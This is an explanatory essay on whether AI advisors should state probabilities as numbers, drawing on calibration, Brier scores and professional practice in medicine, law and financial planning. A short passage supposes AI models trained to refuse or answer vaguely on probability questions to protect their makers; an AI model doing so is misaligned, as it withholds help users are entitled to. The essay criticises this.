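# Should AI advisors give numerical probabilities where human professionals avoid them?

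## What it means to state a probability in words or in numbers

Patients, legal clients and savers regularly ask professionals how likely something is. A professional can answer with a verbal probability, which gives the likelihood in words ("rare", "likely", "good prospects"), or a numerical probability, which gives it as a percentage, a frequency such as 3 in 10, or a numerical range. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note in *Verbal probabilities* that professionals from intelligence analysts to doctors prefer words, often because words seem better suited to a vague judgment, although two readers can have very different numbers in mind for the same word. AI assistants now answer these questions too, and their developers can train them to use either form. People disagree about whether AI assistants should also prefer words, and much of the disagreement is about what a stated probability means.

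Here are three such questions, each with an answer in words, an answer in numbers and a refusal to estimate.

| Question | In words | In numbers | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks whether a treatment will work | "It usually helps." | "It helps about 7 in 10 patients like you." | "Everyone responds differently." |
| A client asks whether she will win her case | "You have good prospects." | "About 60%." | "I can't predict what a court will do." |
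| A saver asks whether his money will last | "You should be comfortable." | "There's about an 80% chance it lasts until you are 95, at your present spending." | "Nobody knows what markets will do." |

Professionals who refuse to predict an outcome are right that they can't know it, but they may still be able to estimate its chance. *The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) Regulations 2013* require officials who decide whether public money should pay for a civil case in England and Wales to classify its prospects. "Very good" means a chance of 80% or more, "good" means at least 60% but less than 80%, and so on down to "poor", which means below 45%. A published list like this, which fixes the numerical range for each word, is a translation table. Two further labels cover cases that the official can't place. A case is "borderline" if disputed law, fact or expert evidence makes it impossible to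 decide whether the chance reaches 50%, and "unclear" if identifiable investigations could be carried out to allow a reliable estimate. Hearing that her case is "unclear" is therefore more useful to a client than hearing "I can't predict what a court will do", which gives her no information about her case.

The regulations also define "success" as a successful outcome at trial or another final hearing, and the official must ignore the possibility of a settlement. Without such a definition, the client's "60%" is hard to use and impossible to check. The probability that the saver's money will last has the same problem unless it specifies a level of spending, because the money might last at one level and run out at another.

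### The chance of the outcome and the chance that the answer is right

Suppose the patient asks an AI which drug doctors normally try first for her condition, and then whether it will work for her. The AI names a drug and is 95% sure that it has named the right one. That 95% is its answer confidence, the chance that its answer is correct. The drug helps about 70% of patients like her. That 70% is an outcome probability, the chance that something happens in the world. Looking the drug up in a textbook might raise the 95% to 99% but would not change the 70%. A patient who hears "I'm 95% confident this is the right drug" could easily think it will almost certainly work.

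Much of the research on AI and uncertainty measures only a model's confidence in its answers. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence that models state before and after reasoning, defines this as the predicted probability that the model's answer is correct. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 publications on models that put their uncertainty into language, also judges confidence by correct answers, so that 45 in 100 answers given at 45% should be right. Medical research can have the same focus. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reworded clinical questions to sound more or less uncertain, but kept the answer options and the correct answer fixed.

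Good results on such tests need not carry over to the patient's second question. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) explain in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that an accurate model should be very confident when every question has a single right answer, but that even the best possible predictor will often have to give a middling probability when the available facts leave the outcome open. They therefore used US census survey responses to build tests in which a model estimates the chance that someone earned more than $50,000 last year, given that person's age, sex and other details. People with identical details have different incomes, so a model that is always sure will often be wrong. "Will the treatment work?", "will I win?" and "will my money last?" are questions of this type.

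### What 70% means for one person

The phrase "7 in 10 patients like you" gives a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. Some medical researchers do not accept that a base rate is also an individual patient's probability. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* gives the example of a patient whose estimated ten-year risk of heart disease is 11%. It says that 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors will develop the disease, but that it is a mistake to tell the patient she has an 11% chance. *Mass medicine vs. personalized medicine* raises the same objection about treatments, because patients within a group differ, perhaps in ways that affect how they respond, and so a 70% success rate in the group may not be any individual patient's probability.

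The view that a probability is a frequency is hard to apply to a single case, because a coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, however fair it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls this the problem of the single case. The main alternative treats a probability as a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which someone with particular information would be willing to bet. On this view, a doctor can assign a probability to one patient's case even when the fact is already settled, such as whether a tumor is benign or malignant before anyone operates.

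In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) works out when the two readings agree. If the doctor knows nothing that separates this patient from the others in the group, the group's frequency is also the right number for her to bet on, even if the patients aren't identical. This seems to meet most of the objection from *Mass medicine*. The patients do differ, and a doctor who can see a relevant difference should use it, but until then 70% is the number her information supports.

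The forecaster must still choose a group. Dawid imagines an insurer who wants the risk that a man named Sam will die within a year. The insurer can match Sam to others by age and sex, then by smoking, then by diet and exercise, and the figure will change with each choice, until Sam is the only person left in the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is its author's chance of living to 80, as a male, as a non-smoker, or as a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. The saver needs this kind of number because his money has to last for the rest of his life. Some groups are plainly more sensible than others, but no rule determines a single correct one, and carelessness about the choice can do harm. Dawid cites the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from a genetics company's website, which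 gave the risk by age 70 as "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes, so the upper limit for a large group was used as the estimate for one woman.

A probability for one person always depends on the information behind it, so two honest advisors who know different things can state different numbers. Dawid goes further and denies that individuals have objective risks for the numbers to match. But anyone can compare an advisor's numbers with what happened over many cases.

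Testing a stated probability takes many cases. Suppose an advisor tells a patient that a treatment has a 70% chance of success, and it fails. Even if 70% was exactly right, the treatment would fail for about 30 in every 100 such patients. The failure is weak evidence against the number, since it would have been twice as probable had the chance of success been 40%. Ten failures in a row would be strong evidence against it, because at 70%, if the cases are independent, the probability of that is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. A single case can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Likewise, one success doesn't show that the advisor was right.

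### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If 100 patients each hear that their treatment has a 70% chance of working, about 70 of the treatments should work. Luck alone will usually put the count anywhere from 61 to 79, so a count of 50 would be cause for concern but a count of 66 would not.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of any single one, and it is surprisingly easy to achieve. Cruz and colleagues point out that someone who states the base rate for every case is calibrated by definition. If treatments work for 70% of patients, a forecaster can tell every patient "70%" without looking at a medical record and still be calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly observes that an AI model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the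 time is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to trust.

This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that happen than to cases that do not. Suppose a colleague orders a blood test for the same 100 patients, then tells 60 of them "90%" and the other 40 "40%". The treatment works for 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40. That is 70 successes again, and she is calibrated too, but her patients have learned something about their own cases. The usual measure of discrimination, the AUROC, pairs each patient whose treatment worked with each patient whose treatment failed. It is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting half. Saying "70%" to everyone scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while the colleague scores 0.79.

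A model can also discriminate well without being calibrated, which can be dangerous. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. On 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor, its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, because the order of the patients wouldn't change. But doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the probability is 10% or higher, and after the division no woman's probability could reach 10%.

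A forecaster can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular groups. Dawid describes a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who always says "50%". His forecasts are well calibrated over the whole year, but on the odd days alone they are not, because it rained on all of them. Somebody assessing a medical forecaster could check calibration separately for women, or for patients over 80.

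### The Brier score

It is useful to have one number that reflects both qualities. The most common one goes back to the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up a long-running argument about how to grade weather forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes it as a mean squared error. Written out for $n$ forecasts, it is

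$$B = \frac{(p_1 - y_1)^2 + (p_2 - y_2)^2 + \dots + (p_n - y_n)^2}{n}$$

where $p_1$ is the stated probability for the first case, and $y_1$ is 1 if the event happened in that case and 0 if it did not, and so on for the others. Lower is better. Suppose the patient's treatment works (forecast 0.7), the client loses (forecast 0.6) and the saver's money lasts (forecast 0.8). The squared gaps are $0.3^2 = 0.09$, $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and their average is 0.163. Most of that comes from the lawsuit, though for the reasons above three cases are far too few to tell whether any of these advisors is good.

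The score becomes more informative when applied to the 100 patients. The table adds a third forecaster, who has the same blood test but expresses no uncertainty. He tells the 60 patients that the treatment will work and the 40 that it won't.

| Forecaster | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 70% to everyone | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Says 90% to 60 patients, 40% to the rest | Yes | 0.79 | 0.15 |
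| Says 100% to the same 60, 0% to the rest | No | 0.79 | 0.22 |

The third forecaster is right about 78 patients out of 100 but scores slightly worse than the one who never looked at a record, because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he believes. Scores still need a fair comparison. If a complication strikes 1 patient in 100, a forecaster with no skill can get a score that seems excellent, 0.0099, by saying "1%" to everybody.

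None of these scores shows whether the evidence can support the number for a particular person. False precision is stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows, as when an advisor says "68%" but could only defend "somewhere between half and three quarters". Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners tend to take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact, so "68%" suggests more knowledge than "70%" does. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, a study of heart disease risk in English primary care, found that reasonable changes in how researchers built a model considerably changed individual patients' risks, but the usual population-level measures of performance did not detect this. Across England, the choice of model could put 3.8 million patients in the wrong category for statin treatment. Yet most clinical prediction models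 give a single figure with no range, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*.

Overreliance is following an AI's advice more than its accuracy warrants. If an AI's forecasts are little better than the base rate, a patient who drops a good treatment because the AI gave it a 30% chance of working has relied on the AI too much. The same is true if the AI said the treatment was "unlikely" to work.

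What should an AI advisor do by default, when the patient asks whether the treatment will work but doesn't mention numbers? What should it do when she asks for a percentage? And which kinds of case call for different answers, such as a common treatment with trial results from thousands of patients and a lawsuit in which the two sides still dispute the facts?

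## How doctors, lawyers and financial advisors state probabilities now

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisors have long had to choose whether to give numerical probabilities, and none of the three professions avoids them altogether. An internist may decline to tell a dying patient how long she has left, yet tell a healthy patient that his chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years is 6%. Many litigators refuse to quote odds, but tax lawyers use standard phrases that their colleagues associate with rough percentages. Financial planners can't predict next year's markets, but they routinely give clients a probability that their savings will last thirty years. Knowing where professionals give numbers makes it easier to judge their reasons for withholding them elsewhere.

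### Medicine

The best-known evidence that doctors withhold numbers comes from Chicago. In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, Lamont and Christakis (2001) telephoned doctors who had just referred cancer patients to one of five hospices and asked each for a best estimate of how long the patient had to live. About two minutes and 20 questions later, they asked what the doctor would tell the patient if the patient or family insisted on an estimate.

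The doctors had a survival estimate for 300 of 311 patients. They would have shared it unchanged with only 37% of those patients, given 40% a different estimate, usually a longer one, and given 23% no estimate. Their median estimate was 75 days, and the median they would have told patients was 90 days. The median patient lived 26 days.

The question was hypothetical, and a doctor may offer a researcher a guess that she wouldn't want a family to plan around. Some doctors may also have forgotten their first answer, although forgetting alone wouldn't explain why 70% of the changes were optimistic. Doctors who were less than 50% confident in their estimate had more than four times the odds of withholding it rather than stating it frankly. Lamont and Christakis cite earlier research suggesting that less confident doctors aren't less accurate, so low confidence may not be a good reason to withhold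 an estimate.

Doctors outside hospices show the same reluctance. *Attitude and Self-reported Practice Regarding Prognostication in a National Sample of Internists* (Christakis and Iwashyna, 1998) reports a survey in which 90% of 697 American internists thought doctors should avoid being too specific when making predictions to patients. Three quarters sometimes found it helpful to shade a prognosis toward the positive, about twice as many as sometimes shaded one toward the negative.

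Newer studies find a similar pattern. *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* (Etkind, Weetman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 205 studies and concluded that most patients want an open conversation, but that doctors often avoid it or only hint. In *Oncologist‐patient‐caregiver decision‐making discussions in the context of advanced cancer*, a small study in an Asian setting, oncologists discussed prognosis in 51% of consultations but gave a number to only 15% of patients. They were far more likely to be explicit if the patient or a relative asked. That may be why doctors seem more forthcoming in second-opinion consultations, which patients initiate. In *Communication about Prognosis during Patient-Initiated Second Opinion Consultations in Advanced Cancer Care*, oncologists discussed prognosis directly in 46 of 56 consultations and life expectancy in 31. The optimistic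 slant also persists. In *Understanding challenges and barriers to quality end-of-life care*, a survey about blood cancers, 88% of respondents framed these conversations around the chance of a cure and only 41% around the chance that the disease was incurable.

"75 days" is not a probability, because a patient can't tell from it how far off it might be. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) tried a format that shows this uncertainty, asking oncologists how long 90%, 50% and 10% of patients similar to each of their own would live. A patient could then hear, for example, that 9 in 10 people like her live longer than three months, half live longer than a year, and 1 in 10 live longer than three years. These estimates were well calibrated for 102 patients with incurable cancer, so a doctor can have a defensible number to give even when cancer is advanced.

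For heart disease, by contrast, a US clinician enters a patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details into the PREVENT equations, which give the percentage chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The 2026 US guideline on cholesterol bases treatment on the result. According to Khan and Eaton's summary in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, clinicians should start cholesterol-lowering drugs at a risk of 5% or more, and between 3% and 5% they should consider them after a discussion with the patient. They should also explain the risk in absolute terms, giving the patient's own chance rather than only a comparison such as "twice the average".

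Verbal descriptions of cardiovascular risk are hardly precise enough for treatment decisions. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, which uses a version of the equations that also counts heart failure, the ten-year risk for a woman with average risk factors ranges from 0.3% to 17.4% between the ages of 30 and 79. A patient who has heard only that her risk is "lowish" can't tell whether it is above a treatment threshold of 5%.

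These percentages are far from certain. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* reports that the PREVENT equations tend to give risks 40% to 50% lower than the formulas they replaced, for a patient with the same risk factors. Someone who was told "8%" under the old formulas might therefore be told "4%" or "5%" today. The guideline replaced the old formulas with better ones because they were inaccurate, but it still states risk as a percentage.

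Cancer doctors can also use calculators such as Predict Breast, a British online tool that takes details of a woman's tumor and estimates how many women in 100 like her will be alive after ten years with surgery alone, and how many more would survive with hormone therapy or chemotherapy. An oncologist who shows patients these estimates may still avoid numbers with a patient whose cancer has spread, partly because the calculator has better data behind it. Its estimates are also usually easier to hear, and the doctor can present them as the output of a published tool, whereas a survival estimate for a dying patient is the doctor's own judgment.

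### Law

American law students learn to make predictions in words. Fore (2019), in *A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find*, reviewed legal writing guides and found that 13 used or recommended "probably" and seven "likely". One guide contrasts "probably" with a "75% chance" and explains, "We're lawyers, not bookies." Some lawyers do quote percentages to clients, but Fore finds wide agreement that most don't. He proposes a table for lawyers that matches words to percentage ranges, as his title does.

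Daniel Kegan, a Chicago lawyer, goes further and thinks lawyers should refuse to give odds. *Don't be an oddsmaker* (Illinois Bar Journal, 2011) reports the argument he made in a state bar newsletter in 2010. Kegan thinks a lawyer who gives a client a percentage chance of winning is probably not competent to do so and will likely violate ethics rules by misleading the client. Win rates vary with the year, the type of claim, the court, the judge and the skill of the lawyers, and it is hard to know which database to consult. Winning may also be worth less than the client imagines, since courts often award only part of the winner's costs and the loser may go bankrupt. Kegan would rather have lawyers explain the stages of a lawsuit and the chances to settle, and respond to the worry behind the client's question.

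Picking a database raises the same problem of choosing a group that Dawid's insurer faced with Sam. It counts against "good prospects" as much as against "65%", because a lawyer with no basis for an estimate has no basis for either. The ethical argument is no stronger. Fore points out that under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, a litigator should explain a client's "prospects of success". A lawyer who says "a fair chance" and means 30% hasn't explained them to a client who takes it to mean 60%. Kegan's point about what winning is worth is stronger, but a lawyer can address it by telling the client what the number covers.

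Lawyers are even more guarded when someone other than the client is asking. Accountants who audit a company routinely ask its lawyers how its lawsuits are likely to end. Under the American Bar Association's 1976 policy on answering these requests, lawyers should offer a prediction only in the "relatively few clear cases" where defeat is either "probable" or "remote", and accountants shouldn't expect a meaningful figure. Fore notes that the two professions also define "probable" differently. Under accounting standards a loss is "probable" if it is likely to occur, but under the lawyers' policy it is "probable" only if the client's chance of winning is "slight". A company that is 70% likely to lose could therefore have a probable loss by its accountants' definition but not by its lawyers'.

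Lawyers have a good reason for silence here that doesn't apply to private advice. They owe their clients confidentiality, and an opponent who learned that the company's own lawyers expected to lose would demand more money to settle.

Elsewhere lawyers do use numbers, mostly because someone needs one to make a decision. Officials who award legal aid in England and Wales must place a case in one of the percentage bands described earlier before they can fund it. Clients who pay for themselves want percentages too. An English litigation lawyer writing for the legal directory Chambers calls them a common and useful tool, and says insurers and outside funders also need them to decide whether to back a claim. This lawyer can't recall ever putting a client's chance above 75%. That could be too cautious, but it could also be accurate, because cases with obvious outcomes usually settle before trial.

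US tax lawyers have gone furthest toward stating numerical probabilities. When they advise on whether a tax position would survive a challenge, they choose from a ranked set of standard phrases, and Fore collected the percentages that commentators attach to each.

| Level of opinion | Usual estimate of the chance that the position is upheld |
|---|---|
| "Will" | 90% or more |
| "Should" | 70–80% |
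| "More likely than not" | Just over 50% |
| "Substantial authority" | About 40% |
| "Realistic possibility of success" (no longer an official standard) | About 1 in 3 |
| "Reasonable basis" | Often 20–30%, though some accept 5–10% |

Several of these phrases come from tax regulations and have legal consequences. For example, a taxpayer whose position had "substantial authority" can escape a penalty for underpaying even if a court rejects the position. So tax lawyers distinguish a 40% chance from a 33% chance, which is more precise than what most litigation clients hear. Fore's sources disagree about whether tax lawyers generally state the percentage or leave it implied by the phrase. Either way, they are predicting what courts would do, and Kegan thinks lawyers can't put a number on that. Tax lawyers' agreement that "should" means 70% to 80% doesn't show that 70% to 80% of "should" opinions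 are right, and this would be hard to check because few tax positions reach a court.

Settlement talks also push lawyers toward numbers, because an offer is a number and the client needs something to compare it with. Some lawyers draw the case as a decision tree, with a probability on each branch. Suppose a client is claiming $500,000. Her lawyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the judge will let the case go to trial and, if it does, a 60% chance that she will win. Her overall chance of winning is

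$$0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

and so the claim is worth $240,000 on average before costs. Suppose she must pay her lawyer $20,000 to get as far as the judge's ruling and another $80,000 if there is a trial. Her average cost is $20,000 plus 80% of $80,000, or $84,000. That leaves $156,000, and an offer of $180,000 is better than the average result of fighting on. If losing would ruin her, she might reasonably accept much less.

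The tree also helps prevent an error that is easy to make when chances are stated in words. Her lawyer could truthfully tell her that she will "probably" get to trial and "probably" win there, and she would be surprised to learn that she is slightly more likely to lose than to win overall. Kegan objects that a lawyer can't simply multiply the chances of each element of a trial to find the chance of winning. He is right if the lawyer estimated each chance in isolation. The 60% has to be the chance of winning a case that has already survived the judge's ruling, and such cases tend to be stronger than average.

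### Finance

Financial planners usually decline to put a probability on a market crash next year, and regulators limit the projections that firms may show the public. Analysts who describe chances in words use vague terms. In one study that Fore cites, financial analysts' interpretations of "fair chance" ranged from 18% to 66%. Retirement planning is the main exception. A saver who is told his money has an 80% chance of lasting is probably hearing the result of a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates his retirement many times with randomly chosen investment returns and calculates the share of runs in which the money lasts. Planners call that share the "probability of success".

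A three-year retirement is short enough to work out by hand. A saver has $100,000 and takes out $36,000 at the start of each year. The remaining money then either gains 20% or loses 10% that year, with equal chances. Only the returns in the first two years matter, so there are four equally likely sequences.

| Year 1 | Year 2 | Left at the start of year 3 | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | +20% | $48,960 | Yes |
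| +20% | −10% | $36,720 | Yes |
| −10% | +20% | $25,920 | No |
| −10% | −10% | $19,440 | No |

His probability of success is 50%. The second and third histories have the same returns in a different order, but an early loss does more damage because he keeps withdrawing from a smaller balance. If he spends $32,500 a year instead, the money runs short only in the last history, and the probability rises to 75%. Over thirty years there are too many possible histories to list, so the program samples perhaps a thousand at random. If the money lasts in 800 of them, the client hears that the probability of success is 80%.

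The result depends heavily on the assumed returns. If a good year brings 15% rather than 20%, the saver who spends $32,500 also runs short in the third history, and his probability of success falls from 75% to 50%. More simulated runs wouldn't reduce this dependence, since every run uses the same assumption.

He is short by only $12.50 in that third history and by $7,075 in the last one, but the simulation counts both as failures. Planners complain that clients don't realize this and hear a 20% chance of failure as a 20% chance of destitution. The standard simulation also assumes that the client will keep spending the same amount as his savings collapse, when most people would cut back. Some planners therefore prefer to call the 20% the chance that he will need to adjust his spending. Another common misreading is to treat the chance of success as a school grade, so that 80% looks mediocre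 and 99% looks like the proper target. A client can usually get to 99%, but he may have to live on much less than he could afford.

Planners have mostly responded to these problems by explaining the number better. The simulation is also part of the software they use every day, much as the PREVENT equations are for doctors, and a planner who shows its result isn't personally vouching for it as much as she would for her own estimate.

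### Whom the reasons protect

Doctors and lawyers both say they lack the data to give probabilities. In Christakis and Iwashyna's survey, 92% of internists were reluctant to make predictions when the clinical situation was uncertain, and 57% felt inadequately trained in prognosis, compared with 7% for diagnosis. When a number would be little better than a guess, withholding it protects the client, who might otherwise rely on it and give up a good treatment or turn down a good settlement. But a professional with weak data can give a wide range, as Stockler and colleagues' oncologists did, or tell the client what is missing, as legal aid officials do when they label a case "unclear". Weak data also cannot explain why so many doctors in Chicago had formed an estimate but would have told the patient a different one.

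Doctors who worry about causing distress also mean to protect the patient. In *‘No right time, no right place’*, a British focus group study, oncologists worried that patients who wanted to fight their cancer would lose hope if they heard its likely course. Zhong and Lynn, responding to Lamont and Christakis, doubted that it is kind or fair to make dying people and their worried relatives work through statistics. Some patients prefer not to know, and doctors should respect that. But for patients who want the conversation, Etkind and colleagues found little evidence that discussing uncertainty reduces hope, though the evidence on distress is mixed. When doctors avoided the subject for reasons other than the patient's wishes, patients and families tended to end up less prepared and less trusting.

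An evasive answer, even one meant to avoid causing distress, can also mislead. In *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, a randomized trial, 302 relatives of people with severe lung disease watched videos of an intensive care doctor who expected the patient to die. Those who saw the doctor answer indirectly or change the subject thought the doctor was more optimistic than did those who saw a direct answer.

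Professionals also fear that clients will hear a number as a promise. Christakis and Iwashyna found that 80% of internists thought patients expected too much certainty. The lawyer writing for Chambers describes a client who hears "70%", begins to think of her claim as a "70% case", and stops thinking about the other 30%. If she loses, she asks how that could have happened. The lawyer suggests explaining the figure by imagining ten judges hearing the same case, with seven finding for her and three against. The lawyer also points out that nobody loses by a percentage, so a client should ask how badly a loss would hurt as well as how likely it is.

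Lawyers fear this partly for the client's sake, since she may reject a sensible settlement because she feels sure of winning, and partly for their own, since they will have to face her afterward. This is a weak argument for using words instead of numbers, because a client can also hear "good prospects" as a promise, and a lawyer who said "70%" can point to the 30% chance of losing.

Some doctors avoid numbers because they doubt that people will understand them. *Impact of psychoeducation on oncology-related knowledge and attitudes* cites a review in which oncologists gave general time frames because patients tend to misinterpret numbers. *Proceedings of the First Curing Coma Campaign NIH Symposium* describes a study of severe brain injury in which families preferred numerical probabilities, but doctors tended to use words, partly because they underestimated the families' ability to understand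 numbers.

The remaining reasons mainly protect the professional. Half of the internists thought patients might lose confidence in them after a mistaken prognosis, and 28% thought colleagues would. Fore acknowledges that using words can be a way to avoid accountability, since a vague prediction is harder to second-guess after a bad result. A lawyer who said "good prospects" can claim after a defeat to have meant 55%. The distaste for sounding like a bookie also protects the dignity of the profession and does nothing for the client. AI assistants have no professional dignity to defend, but the companies that build them have reputations, and it is easier to fault a company for an answer of "70%" than for "it's hard to say".

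## The case for giving numbers by default

Advocates of numbers think an advisor asked how likely something is should give a percentage, a frequency or a range, then explain it in words. Rothkopf (2018), in *Litigation Superforecasting Survey Results Part 1*, argues that a lawyer who writes a phrase such as "good prospects" should also give the percentage she had in mind, because otherwise "miscommunication and confusion are guaranteed". His firm funds other people's lawsuits, so he has a commercial interest in lawyers quoting percentages. Researchers who study risk communication and weather forecasting make much the same case without that interest. All of them wrote about human advisors, so applying their arguments to AI is an inference, and it works better for some arguments than for others.

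### Decisions that turn on the size of the chance

The US National Weather Service has attached numerical probabilities to its rain forecasts since the 1960s. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, give as one of the two main advantages that people need quantities to make rational decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a client would receive $100,000 if she won a lawsuit, and that suing would cost her $30,000 whether she won or lost. She breaks even at a 30% chance of winning, since

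$$0.3 \times \$100{,}000 = \$30{,}000$$

With a 20% chance of winning, she would lose $10,000 on average by suing, and with a 40% chance she would gain $10,000. Her lawyer could truthfully call either chance "a real possibility", so that phrase wouldn't help her decide.

Another client with the same claim might have a cheaper lawyer and face costs of $10,000. She breaks even at 10%, so on average she gains by suing whether her chance of winning is 20% or 40%. An advisor who tells both clients "it's probably not worth it" is combining an estimate of their chance of winning with an assumption about what each stands to lose. Giving the chance separately, as a number, lets each client apply it to her own situation. This matters even more for an AI, which answers similar questions from many people and often doesn't know how much money they have or how much they would mind a side effect.

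The exact probability doesn't always affect a decision. For example, a patient with a serious disease should probably accept a cheap, harmless treatment whether it has a 20% or a 40% chance of working. But an AI often can't tell whether the probability would affect a user's decision, which is a reason to give it by default.

### Forecasts that someone can score

A lawyer who says that a client has "a real possibility" of winning can't be shown to be wrong, because the phrase allows for a loss. A single forecast of 70% is almost as hard to prove wrong, but anyone can check a hundred of them by seeing whether about 70 of the clients won. That check works for "a real possibility" only if the lawyer says what share of wins the phrase means.

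Wintle and colleagues point out that when words have agreed numerical translations, verbal forecasts can be checked and forecasters can get feedback. The accountability argument therefore supports translation tables, such as the one Fore proposes for lawyers, as well as plain numbers. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, used a similar system in 1906. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports that he gave each of 1,951 weather predictions a weight, with 5 for "almost certain" and 3 for "doubtful". The "almost certain" predictions came true 98.5% of the time, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. Few people who heard "doubtful" would have guessed that the prediction had nearly a four in five chance of being right.

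Most individual professionals have too few comparable cases to check whether their probabilities are accurate. Suppose a lawyer tells 20 clients over several years that they have a 70% chance of winning. Even if she is exactly right, luck alone will usually put the number of wins anywhere from 10 to 18. Nobody could tell from her record whether she is more accurate than a colleague who says "70%" to clients whose real chance is 55%. If 2,000 clients heard an accurate "70%", the share of wins would usually fall between 68% and 72%, so the colleague's error would be obvious over that many cases. Hardly any lawyer advises 2,000 clients on similar claims, but a widely used AI could answer that many similar questions in a short time, which makes this part of the case for numbers stronger for an AI than for a person.

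To check an AI's probabilities, someone still has to find out how each case turned out. The conversation normally ends long before the lawsuit does, and by the time a three-year case reaches judgment, the developer will probably have replaced the model. Developers can test a new model on past cases with known outcomes, but they have to set up those tests deliberately, however many questions the model answers.

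Rothkopf also argues that choosing a number makes a forecast more accurate, because the forecaster has to think carefully about her reasoning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting tournaments inspired his survey. Rothkopf's argument is about human thinking, however, and asking an AI for a percentage may not improve its estimate.

### Fear of blame

A doctor who gives vague answers because she fears blame is at least protecting her reputation and livelihood. An AI has neither to protect, so if it gives a patient a vague answer for the same reason, the patient is worse off and the AI gains nothing.

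Fear of blame can distort advice, as it has in weather forecasting. Glenn Stallard, who worked in the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office in the 1960s, complained in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that forecasters often made flat predictions of rain or no rain "to avoid criticism", even when they couldn't do so accurately. Forecasters can also use probabilities to avoid criticism. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a trial in Salt Lake City in which eight forecasters gave probabilities of rain that were mostly too high. This may have been hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about being caught in the rain without one. Somebody had to compare the forecasts with the weather to notice the bias, so the argument about blame depends partly on the argument about scoring.

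The company that built the AI can still damage its reputation or lose a lawsuit, so it may prefer vague answers, but that doesn't make them any better for the user. But if people blame companies heavily for every "80%" that turns out badly, companies may train their models to refuse such questions, which would leave users worse off than a vague estimate would.

### How weather forecasters came to state probabilities

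The Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued numerical rain probabilities as early as 1920, but for decades most American forecasters used words. When Francis Reichelderfer took over the Bureau in the late 1930s, he promised less vague forecasts. TIME reported that his forecasters would use "the weasel word 'probably'" less often. Leaving out "probably" makes a forecast sound clearer but hides the forecaster's uncertainty.

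According to Stallard, by the 1960s some forecasters used "chance" to mean a probability of 50% and others used it to mean one below 20%. From February 1963 to January 1965, the Philadelphia office tried having the forecaster on duty assign numerical probabilities four times a day instead. The table gives some results for forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead.

| Stated chance of rain or snow | Number of forecasts | How often it rained or snowed |
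|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41 | 83% |
| 70% | 32 | 69% |
| 50% | 23 | 52% |
| 30% | 68 | 33% |
| 10% | 198 | 10% |

The forecasters still relied partly on judgment, because the statistical methods of the time covered only some seasons and forecast periods. So an experienced person can give well-calibrated numbers without a formula.

In a September 1965 memo, the Weather Bureau told selected offices that they would receive rain probabilities for a six-month test, "not for public release". Murphy and colleagues date the national program from 1965, while *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973) says the forecast system started in spring 1966, after the test period.

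Forecasters and the public both resisted numerical probabilities in rain forecasts at first. The main fear was that people wouldn't understand the numbers, and as late as 1980 some meteorologists still wanted to stop publishing them. Murphy and colleagues tested this fear on 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 39% knew that a 30% chance of rain meant the chance at a particular point, and most of the others thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. But when the forecast was "precipitation is likely", only 28% knew that it referred to a particular point. On one question about the probability itself, 90% chose the right meaning. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result suggests that removing the numbers would not have removed the confusion. The remedy was to explain what event the forecast covered, and an AI that gives a client a probability has to do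 the same.

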